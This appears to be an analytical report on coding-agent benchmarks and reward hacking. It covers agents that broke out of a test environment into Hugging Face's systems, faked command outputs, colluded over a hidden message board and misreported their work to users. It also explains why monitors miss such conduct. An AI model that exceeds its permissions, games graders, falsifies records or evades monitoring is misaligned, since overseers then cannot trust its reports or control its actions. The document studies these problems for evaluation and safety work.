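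Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks once. Agent A passes 40 honestly and 30 by looking up the fix. Agent B passes 55, all honestly. Agent C passes 50 honestly and 14 by looking up the fix. When the evaluator repeats the runs that involved lookups and blocks access to the fixes, A solves 12 of its 30 tasks and C solves 8 of its 14.

| Treatment of lookups | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Ranking |
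|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 70% | 55% | 64% | A, C, B |
| Count as failures | 40% | 55% | 50% | B, C, A |
| Exclude the runs | 57.1% | 55% | 58.1% | C, A, B |
| Rerun without access | 52% | 55% | 58% | C, B, A |
| Report two scores, with lookups and without access | 70% and 52% | 55% and 55% | 64% and 58% | Depends on the use |

Each of the first four rules produces a different ranking. Counting lookups as failures gives the clean pass rate. This rate suits a test of whether agents obey a stated ban, but it understates their ability.

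Excluding the runs is the hardest rule to defend because it lets the agent's own behaviour determine which tasks count. Gui found that agents tend to search for answers when they are stuck, so exclusion removes mostly hard tasks and raises the scores of the agents that cheat most. This is why A overtakes B.

Rerunning gives the best estimate of performance on private code, but it costs more. It can also be unfair if the evaluator reruns only flagged tasks, because an agent that looked for the fix and still failed gets a second attempt that an agent that failed honestly doesn't. Rerunning every task without access avoids this problem.

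Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows how much the choice can matter. According to Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved a public fix in 63% of its passes, but its score fell only 14 points without access. Counting the lookups as failures would have removed 63% of its original score, which is more than 14 points if that score was above about 22%. In that case, the model could evidently solve many of those tasks without help.

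A model can still remember a solution after an evaluator removes access to it. Compagna (2026), at the security company Endor Labs, rescored several agents on the company's benchmark after finding that some had used leaked files and others had recalled the published patches. To prevent recall, an evaluator needs tasks newer than the model's training data.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

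Even a perfect rule for lookups can't repair a benchmark with faulty tasks. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix such faults in the original SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Companies came to rely on the scores in launch announcements and sales presentations.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found that 59.4% of them had tests that could reject working solutions. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark has this flaw. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. The public fixes might also have been in models' training data.

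OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. If the estimate is right, the top-scoring model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because some tests were too lenient or because it had details that the instructions left out.

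Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would state:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed;
- which unstated requirements the tests impose;
- what the evaluator did to limit leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its Expert-SWE benchmark without disclosing what was in it. Even for SWE-bench Verified and Pro, OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task, so others can't exclude the faulty tasks and recalculate old scores.

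Most of the items on this list describe the tasks. To judge lookups, a reader would also need to know which sources were off limits, how many runs the monitor flagged, how often people disagreed with it, and how the evaluator scored those runs. Publishing the trajectories would let others check this information, but it would also put more solutions online for later agents to find.

### Users buy results

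If users care only about getting a working patch, evaluators should improve the tests rather than grade the method. The tests do need improving. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified, although the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows the agent only tests of each feature separately and withholds tests that combine several features as a real user would. Such tests could catch many of the partial fixes that AgentLens found, though probably not a copied upstream fix.

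Users also care about things a test suite doesn't measure, including deleted files, disobeyed instructions and false reports. An evaluator can check for these without deciding how a programmer should think. General grades for good process are harder to justify because they reward conformity. On one RigorBench task, adding a login system to a website, the basic harness scored 0.82 by writing a familiar solution immediately, while Agent-Rigor scored 0.53 after following its planning routine.

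The harm could be greater in training, where Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their scores, as do Madiraju and Madiraju. An agent rewarded for RigorBench's exploration measure could raise its score by reading fewer files before making a change, or by editing files unrelated to the bug.

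## An incident at OpenAI and records of everyday use

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got past their isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. In August, OpenAI explained the causes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. On the same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation.

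The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag, as in Cybench. OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was correct, so the score measured only the outcome. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records for similar behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Some episodes with this behaviour earned a reward, so training reinforced it.

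OpenAI gives two examples. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up that exposed the original, copied it and received the reward. In the other, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward.

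The second task was broken, and no published answer was involved. The agent produced exactly what the instructions asked for, so better tests of the result would not have caught the problem. Only the record of the run showed that the agent had gone far beyond its intended permissions. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but says it's difficult to ensure that every problem in a large training run can be solved as intended.

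OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the later behaviour. It also points out that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, so it is hard to decide which shortcuts to penalise.

### The tasks no model had solved

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

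(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47

This fits the earlier calculation that agents gain the most from cheating when honest work can't succeed. But agents on unsolved tasks also tend to work longer, and OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. The figures don't separate the effect of an impossible task from that of extra time.

The number of impossible tasks may be larger than 198. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Even 30% would be about 269 tasks. If that estimate is right, models had produced correct flags on at least 71 tasks that can't be solved in the intended way. They might have used a different flaw in the same program or found the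 flag by cheating, and checking only the flag doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### A check that did not exist

Many agents worked out the correct flag within hours from public information about the benchmark, and could have submitted it and passed. Some instead continued for days because they believed that a second check, of the record of their run, would fail them if they had not used the specified flaw.

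The belief was reasonable, because the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which they took to describe such a check, and Wijk and colleagues report that the task instructions said any other approach would fail. OpenAI had not built the check into its version of the test, so the extra work could not improve the agents' scores.

The suspected check changed the agents' behavior. The agents described one that had seen the flag too early as "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at it. A penalty for forbidden lookups is meant to have this effect, but here the agents were protecting their records so they could later stage a solution that looked legitimate.

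Other agents tried to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear interest in tampering in at least 20% of them. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked command outputs. All the fakes the researchers found were small tests of the technique, and they found no agent that had managed to erase earlier evidence.

One agent's reasoning closely resembles the expected-reward calculation. It had prepared a way to interfere with the scoring, but noted that a strict judge would reject the result anyway. It estimated that the interference would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%, so it dropped the plan shortly before submitting. However, it still had the flag it had obtained improperly.

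On an impossible task, an agent can satisfy a process check only by making the record look honest. In Dreadnode's test, where warnings reduced cheating, most models could solve at least some of the puzzles honestly. This difference may be why the suspected check had a worse effect than the warnings.

A real check might have caught the copied flags and the attempts to disguise them, and in training it could have lowered the reward for both, but the incident doesn't show how well it would have worked. The incident does show that the record has to be kept where the agent can't alter it. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, yet the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues contained faked outputs. The graders may use a different log, but neither account explains the discrepancy. The steps needed to set up a fake remained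 visible in the transcripts, so someone reading the whole run had a better chance of noticing it than someone checking only the final commands.

The agents were much more candid in their visible reasoning. They openly discussed their plans to deceive the grader and seemed uninterested in disguising them, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read them. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on visible reasoning. If so, that is a reason to read the reasoning without using it to set the reward.

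### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI describes the attempt to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents focused more on how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

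The second account better explains what the agents did after they had the flags, since another copy of the answer would not have helped them. But the investigators didn't check these classifications carefully, and many agents may have wanted other agents' records as clues to the scoring. The distinction matters less for a training penalty than it seems, because grading code is also a forbidden source. A monitor that checked only for copied solutions would have missed much of the activity.

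Neither motive fully explains why some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. A reward for each agent's own result would not directly encourage this, although several of those agents believed they had already lost their chance of passing. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The agents' self-sacrifice lends some support to his objection, since more accurate grading of each task would not obviously have prevented it.

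The two accounts also rest on much of the same evidence. OpenAI supplied the data for the outside investigation and could redact non-public information, and its own report drew on the investigators' findings. The investigators were unpaid and spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training, so that part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

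### What one case can establish

The incident shows that outcome rewards reinforced out-of-bounds behaviour in a leading company's training, not only in experiments designed to provoke it. It also shows that agents that misunderstand the grading will put great effort into a result they could have had without any. It doesn't show how much the training contributed to the intrusion.

The test also included impossible tasks, some agents could work for days, and they had found a way to communicate. OpenAI had left out the instructions and safeguards that it uses in its products. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 took part in the attack. The case drew attention because of the harm they did. It is therefore weak evidence of how often a similar model would behave this way in other circumstances.

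OpenAI later changed one of these conditions by running preliminary tests with the system prompt and harness from its products. The tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. If that result holds, behavior learned in training may depend heavily on the agent's instructions and the software around it. But the prompt and the harness changed together, so the tests don't show which mattered more.

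To measure the effect of the reward, OpenAI could train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one with a penalty for out-of-bounds probing and one without. It could then give both copies solvable and unsolvable tasks, with equal time and no way to communicate. OpenAI has not published such an experiment.

### Rewarding an agent for stopping

OpenAI responded by using more graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward the agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears during training. Depending on severity, it will contain the model immediately, correct the problem during the run or correct it before the next run. It also expanded its monitoring and tightened its rules for responding to alerts.

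A reward for stopping deals with the impossible tasks more directly than a larger penalty would. The difficulty is deciding when to give it, since a task that no model has solved may be impossible or merely hard. A trainer could avoid some of this uncertainty by deliberately making some tasks impossible, for example by removing a necessary file, and mixing them with similar tasks that can be solved. The trainer would then know on which tasks the agent should stop.

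The agent also needs a way to report the problem. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none of the agents did so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task or that they had nobody to tell. A grader can reward a request for clarification only if the environment lets the agent make one.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights of the new rewards or a comparison of models trained with and without them. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to circumvent controls or take potentially destructive actions in realistic computer environments. That is encouraging, but too much else changed between the two models to attribute the improvement to the graders.

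### Severe cases in ordinary sessions

The incident involved a cybersecurity test with weakened safeguards, whereas most coding agents work for a user who can read their messages and interrupt them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, mentioned earlier, looked for misconduct in about 8,600 sessions of this more common kind. The study is by Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI agents.

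About 5,000 of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers had agreed to share, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff. Zhang looked for two kinds of behaviour. "Overselling" means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening checks or reviews without the user's permission, for example by disabling tests or merging unapproved code.

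Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a detailed set of rules. It marked a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant, such as inventing test results, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The team refined the rules by reading samples of flagged cases and comparing the verdicts with a small set of human labels.

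In one severe case, an agent asked the user 16 questions about a planned feature, but a broken tool returned every reply empty. The agent invented an answer to each question, saved the answers as the user's decisions and presented a summary. In a milder case, an agent listed a link in a website's menu under "Verified working", although it could not see the linked page without logging in. Under the judge's rules, this is overselling but not severe, because the user could check the menu at a glance.

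| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The rates of about 2% therefore apply only to the public sessions. Combining both sources gives about 1.1% for each behaviour. At the SWE-chat rate, a developer who ran 20 sessions a week would see a severe overstatement about once every three weeks, compared with about once a year at Transluce's rate. The study doesn't explain the gap, which could reflect different models, tasks or users. Zhang also warns against comparing models within the study, because each one handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

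The second model reviewed only the cases that the first had called severe. This reduces false alarms but can't catch severe cases that the first model missed, so the true rates could be higher.

### Why test results give such different rates

These figures are far below the rates in many tests, such as OverclaimBench, where most reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts.

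Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions, including a version of SWE-chat. They counted a problem only if the developer objected to it or corrected the agent, and found 16,118 such episodes. The agent had misreported its work in 22.6% of them, or about 18 false reports for every 100 sessions, although one session could contain several. Unlike Zhang, they included minor cases. They missed false reports that the developer did not notice or fixed without comment.

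Tests also select for difficult situations. OverclaimBench's reviews were deliberately demanding, while in an ordinary session the user may ask for a small change that the agent can easily make and check. A test designer also knows which files the agent should have read or which rule it should have followed, but a judge reading an ordinary transcript has to infer this from the conversation and may not see what the user knew or did elsewhere.

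Real sessions have one clear advantage because the agent has less reason to suspect a test. But neither of Zhang's categories covers forbidden lookups, so a low rate of monitor evasion doesn't mean that forbidden lookups are rare. Many lookups in these sessions would also be legitimate. To estimate how often agents look up forbidden information in everyday use, researchers would need to find sessions in which users had ruled out particular sources, and judge those sessions by the same standard they apply to tests.

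## The difficulty of monitoring every run

A developer who penalises forbidden lookups in training has to check every run that affects the model, and a company that wants to catch them in daily use may have millions of sessions to check. Even a clear rule is hard to apply at that scale, because long runs cost money to read and even a small error rate produces many errors.

### The cost of reading a run

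*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 coding runs for testing reward hack detectors, averaging about 26 turns each. The researchers showed a judge model at most ten runs at once because several models could read only 200,000 tokens, which implies at most about 20,000 tokens per run. By the end of its training, the Qwen Team's agent averaged 130 turns per run. If its turns were as long as those in TRACE, each run would contain up to 100,000 tokens, and a million runs would contain up to 100 billion.

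If a judge model costs $1 per million tokens, reading all those runs once would cost $100,000. A judge at ten times the price would cost $1 million. Producing the runs usually costs more than reading them once, so price alone doesn't prevent a cheap model from reading every run. Repeated readings by the strongest models are harder to afford, but they may be necessary, because Claude tended to overlook cheating in Dreadnode's longer transcripts.

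Detectors that read a model's internal activity need much less computation. The most accurate one that Jiang and colleagues tested added only 8 milliseconds, because it reused values that the agent had already calculated while writing. One version can raise an alarm before the agent finishes writing its code. However, the agent they tested was a small model that wrote at most 600 tokens per turn. These detectors also require access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator usually has to read the text instead.

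The usual compromise is to check every run with a method that uses few resources and send only suspicious runs to reviewers that use more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

If a first check wrongly clears a run, later reviewers never see it and can't correct the mistake. When Jiang and colleagues labelled their training data, they first sent a judge model only the runs that had passed the visible tests or changed them. An audit of the rest found failed attempts to cheat, such as runs in which the agent emptied the test file but submitted no solution. Judging those kinds of run in full added 8,413 cases, about a quarter of all the shortcuts in the final dataset. A developer can look for such gaps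 by regularly sending reviewers a random sample of the runs that the first check cleared.

A random sample is also enough to estimate how often agents cheat. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 10,000 runs will usually give an estimate within 0.3 percentage points. But sampling doesn't work for penalties. A trainer who read one run in ten would miss at least 90% of the cheating, and GRPO can reinforce a missed cheat as strongly as it discourages a caught one. Training would then reinforce cheating on average, and a larger penalty would not help. To use a sample, the trainer would have to read whole groups of attempts and train only on those, wasting the rest.

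### False alarms in a million runs

Suppose agents misbehave in 2% of a million runs. A monitor catches 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

- correct flags: 20,000 × 0.9 = 18,000
- false flags: 980,000 × 0.05 = 49,000

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flags, or about 27%, are correct. With p for the share of runs that involve misconduct, d for the share of those that the monitor catches and f for the share of honest runs that it flags, the general formula is:

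share of flags that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The result depends heavily on p. The next table keeps the monitor the same and varies the rate of misconduct.

| Runs with misconduct | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 26.9% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 66.7% |
| 33% | 297,000 | 33,500 | 89.9% |

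The top two rates are close to the rates of severe overselling that Transluce found in its own sessions and in public ones, and the bottom one is close to Dreadnode's rate without an instruction. A monitor that looks reliable in a test full of cheating can therefore be wrong about most of the runs it flags in ordinary use. As successful training makes the agent cheat less, a larger share of the flags also falls on honest runs, even if the monitor is as accurate as before.

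The 67,000 flags are too many for people to review. At ten minutes each, they would take about 11,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly six people, and nearly three-quarters of that time would be spent reviewing honest runs. For nine in ten flags to be correct at a misconduct rate of 2%, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.2% of honest runs, 25 times fewer than in this example.

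A training penalty can tolerate more errors. The earlier inequality depends on how much more often the monitor flags cheating than honest work, and here that gap is 85 percentage points, however rare cheating is. False flags scattered at random mostly add noise. They do more harm if they all fall on one useful habit, such as reading old commits.

A second check can remove many of the false flags before anyone acts on them. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would confirm 16,200 of the correct flags and only 2,450 of the false ones, so about 87% of the confirmed flags would be correct. That share would be lower if the two judges tended to wrongly flag the same runs.

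### How accurate the detectors are

Deshpande and colleagues made the TRACE runs by having Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic coding sessions based on a list of 54 kinds of reward hacking, along with honest sessions that looked suspicious at first. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions and accepted about 81%. The final set has 517 runs, 249 of them honest.

GPT-5.2, the best of the six models tested as judges, scored 45% when it judged each run alone and 63% when it compared runs in a group. The score is macro F1, which averages performance on cheating runs and honest ones. With TRACE's mix of runs, a coin toss would score about 50%, and a judge that never flagged anything would score about 33%. A low score can come from missed cheating even when a judge makes few false accusations. Claude Opus 4.5, when judging runs alone, flagged no honest runs but missed most of the cheating. Training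 with such a judge would rarely punish honest work but would keep rewarding most cheating.

Judges can identify cheating better when they compare a run with those of other agents. Showing the models five runs together instead of one improved their ability to name the kind of cheating by about 35%, and larger groups brought smaller gains. GRPO already produces groups of attempts, so a trainer could make these comparisons without generating more runs. But the judges did better when most of the runs in a group were honest, so comparison would help least once an agent cheats in most of its attempts. Ten long runs might also be more than the judge can read at once.

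The results for forbidden lookups are among the worst. When judges detected test tampering, they usually named it correctly, scoring between 0.6 and 0.95. They scored between 0 and 0.4 for categories that include leaked information and tool misuse. Judges sometimes excused a shortcut because the user in the transcript had accepted it, or because the agent had described it openly.

These scores are for general judges that were not given a list of the kinds of cheating to look for. A monitor given a list of the forbidden pages and commits has an easier task. The models also date from January 2026, and newer ones may do better. Jiang and colleagues' detector did far better on its own task, scoring a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time. But it was trained on that model's own shortcuts, and ranking attempts well within each problem doesn't guarantee a low false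 alarm rate when one threshold applies to every problem.

### Judges that make the same mistake

In TRACE, the three best judge models agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts. When Deshpande and colleagues ran the same model three times, its verdicts matched 90.1% of the time. Using a different model therefore added little more than running the same one again. Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy, because repeated verdicts on tool misuse never varied even though the judges were bad at identifying it.

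All three judges wrongly flagged the same 3.5% of honest runs. If each had independently flagged 5%, all three would have agreed on only about one honest run in 8,000. Some of this overlap is probably because the honest runs were written to look suspicious. But if the rate were the same in the earlier example, requiring all three models to agree would still leave about 34,000 honest runs flagged.

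A small test by Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, shows how a vague rule can cause such an error. In its *Behavior scoring vs output scoring for coding agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix 30 bugs in Django. It was allowed to find code only with a particular search tool, and could not explore the project with commands such as grep, which searches text for a pattern. The first monitor flagged every command that contained the word grep or a similar one. Only two of the nine flagged runs had broken the rule. In five others, the agent had used grep to pick out the pass and fail lines in its own test results. In the remaining two, it had searched a file it had already opened and listed the search tool's stored data.

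A model judge made the same mistake as the first monitor in five of the seven false cases. The two agreed 93% of the time, so both looked reliable until someone read the transcripts. The developers then wrote rules for borderline cases, such as whether an agent may use grep on a file that the search tool has just found. After that, the two monitors agreed on 89 of 90 runs. In the remaining run, the agent made three permitted searches and one forbidden one, and the judge missed the forbidden one.

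The numbers are tiny, but they illustrate how shared errors affect the earlier calculation. If a second judge repeated five of every seven false flags, it would confirm 35,000 of the 49,000. Even if it also confirmed 90% of the correct flags, only about 32% of the confirmed flags would be right, compared with 87% if the two judges' errors were independent.

At first, the judge also counted commands as violations when the software had blocked them. Braintrust told it to ignore these commands because they had never run. Ignoring them makes sense when testing whether an agent obtained forbidden information, but a trainer who wants agents to stop trying to obtain it would count them.

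### Honest work and missing evidence

Forbidden lookups are harder to judge than most cheating because they resemble ordinary research. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the cheating it sees in training consists of finding answers on public websites or in version history. A monitor often can't distinguish such a search from honest work using the command alone. It also needs information about what the task allowed, what the page or commit contained, and whether the agent used that content.

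The record of a run may not contain everything a monitor needs. A log of commands shows that the agent ran a script, but not necessarily what the script downloaded. A network log shows which site the agent contacted, but may not show which page the agent read if the connection was encrypted. In long runs, the harness may also replace earlier steps with a summary to save space, which is known as context compaction. OpenAI found that agents had abused this feature to try to hide how they had obtained an answer. A monitor therefore needs a copy of every original step.

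Monitoring customers' sessions also raises a privacy problem. A full trajectory can contain a company's source code, passwords and personal data, and a model judge or human reviewer would see all of it. Providers could limit this exposure by running simple rules or probes where the code already is and sending out only the verdict. But a verdict can't be checked without the transcript, and the Braintrust developers found their monitor's errors only by reading transcripts. Providers could also ask customers for permission to read a small sample, as the developers whose logs are in SWE-chat gave, although customers with the most sensitive code would be the least likely to agree.

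### Visible reasoning becomes less informative

An agent's visible reasoning can settle some of these ambiguous cases, for instance if the agent writes that it is looking for the original fix. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring this reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. That advantage now looks less secure, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

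AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Deciding to look for a fix in a later commit takes far less thought than solving such problems, so if an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a lookup, that is weak evidence that the agent didn't plan one.

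AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied what makes models better at reasoning without written steps and at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. The first ability improved when initial training made models better at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve the second. Neither ability perfectly predicts how well a monitor will work, because a model that can hide its reasoning may not do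 so. But these training methods and design changes are ordinary ways of improving a model. A developer who avoids teaching agents to mislead a monitor by never penalising their visible reasoning could still find that it reveals less with each generation.

This is a change from March 2026, when OpenAI found that models struggled to control their reasoning even when they knew someone was monitoring it. Larger models already had more control then, which fits the later result.

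Monitoring actions alone isn't a complete substitute. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of the test runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

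A forbidden lookup can take a single command, which makes it more like the easy sandbox escapes. But a monitor for lookups can check against a list of forbidden sources, which is a more specific task than watching for any way out of a sandbox.

*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Both trends would make a flag less likely to be correct. If misconduct fell from 2% to 0.5% of runs, the monitor's catch rate fell from 90% to 60%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, only about 6% of flags would be correct.

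### OpenAI's coverage before and after July 2026

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI mainly monitored visible reasoning when its own staff used coding agents, and less during research work such as training and testing. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were taking a test, so they were working where monitoring was weaker. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is a useful check on a known case, but it doesn't show how often the system would raise false alarms or what it would miss in a new incident.

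Staff also had to decide how to respond to the activity they detected. On 27 June, a separate security tool had already alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue.

OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools. It has extended monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models, as well as its staff's coding agents. The monitors look at the available reasoning, the agent's actions and patterns across several actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and says that any reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models should continue only if it has structured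 safety documentation.

When a monitor detects something concerning, the system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the security, safety and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The new rule makes pausing the default, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

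Such a rule is practical only for rare alerts. Spending half an hour on each of the 49,000 false flags in the earlier example would take 24,500 hours. Most forbidden lookups in training would also be too minor to wake anyone, so they would need an automatic penalty or a later review.

Auto-review, a check in OpenAI's coding product, takes less compute because a second model examines only the actions that need special permission, before they run. In OpenAI's early experiments on runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It would be less useful against lookups, because an agent with ordinary web access may not need special permission to open a public pull request.
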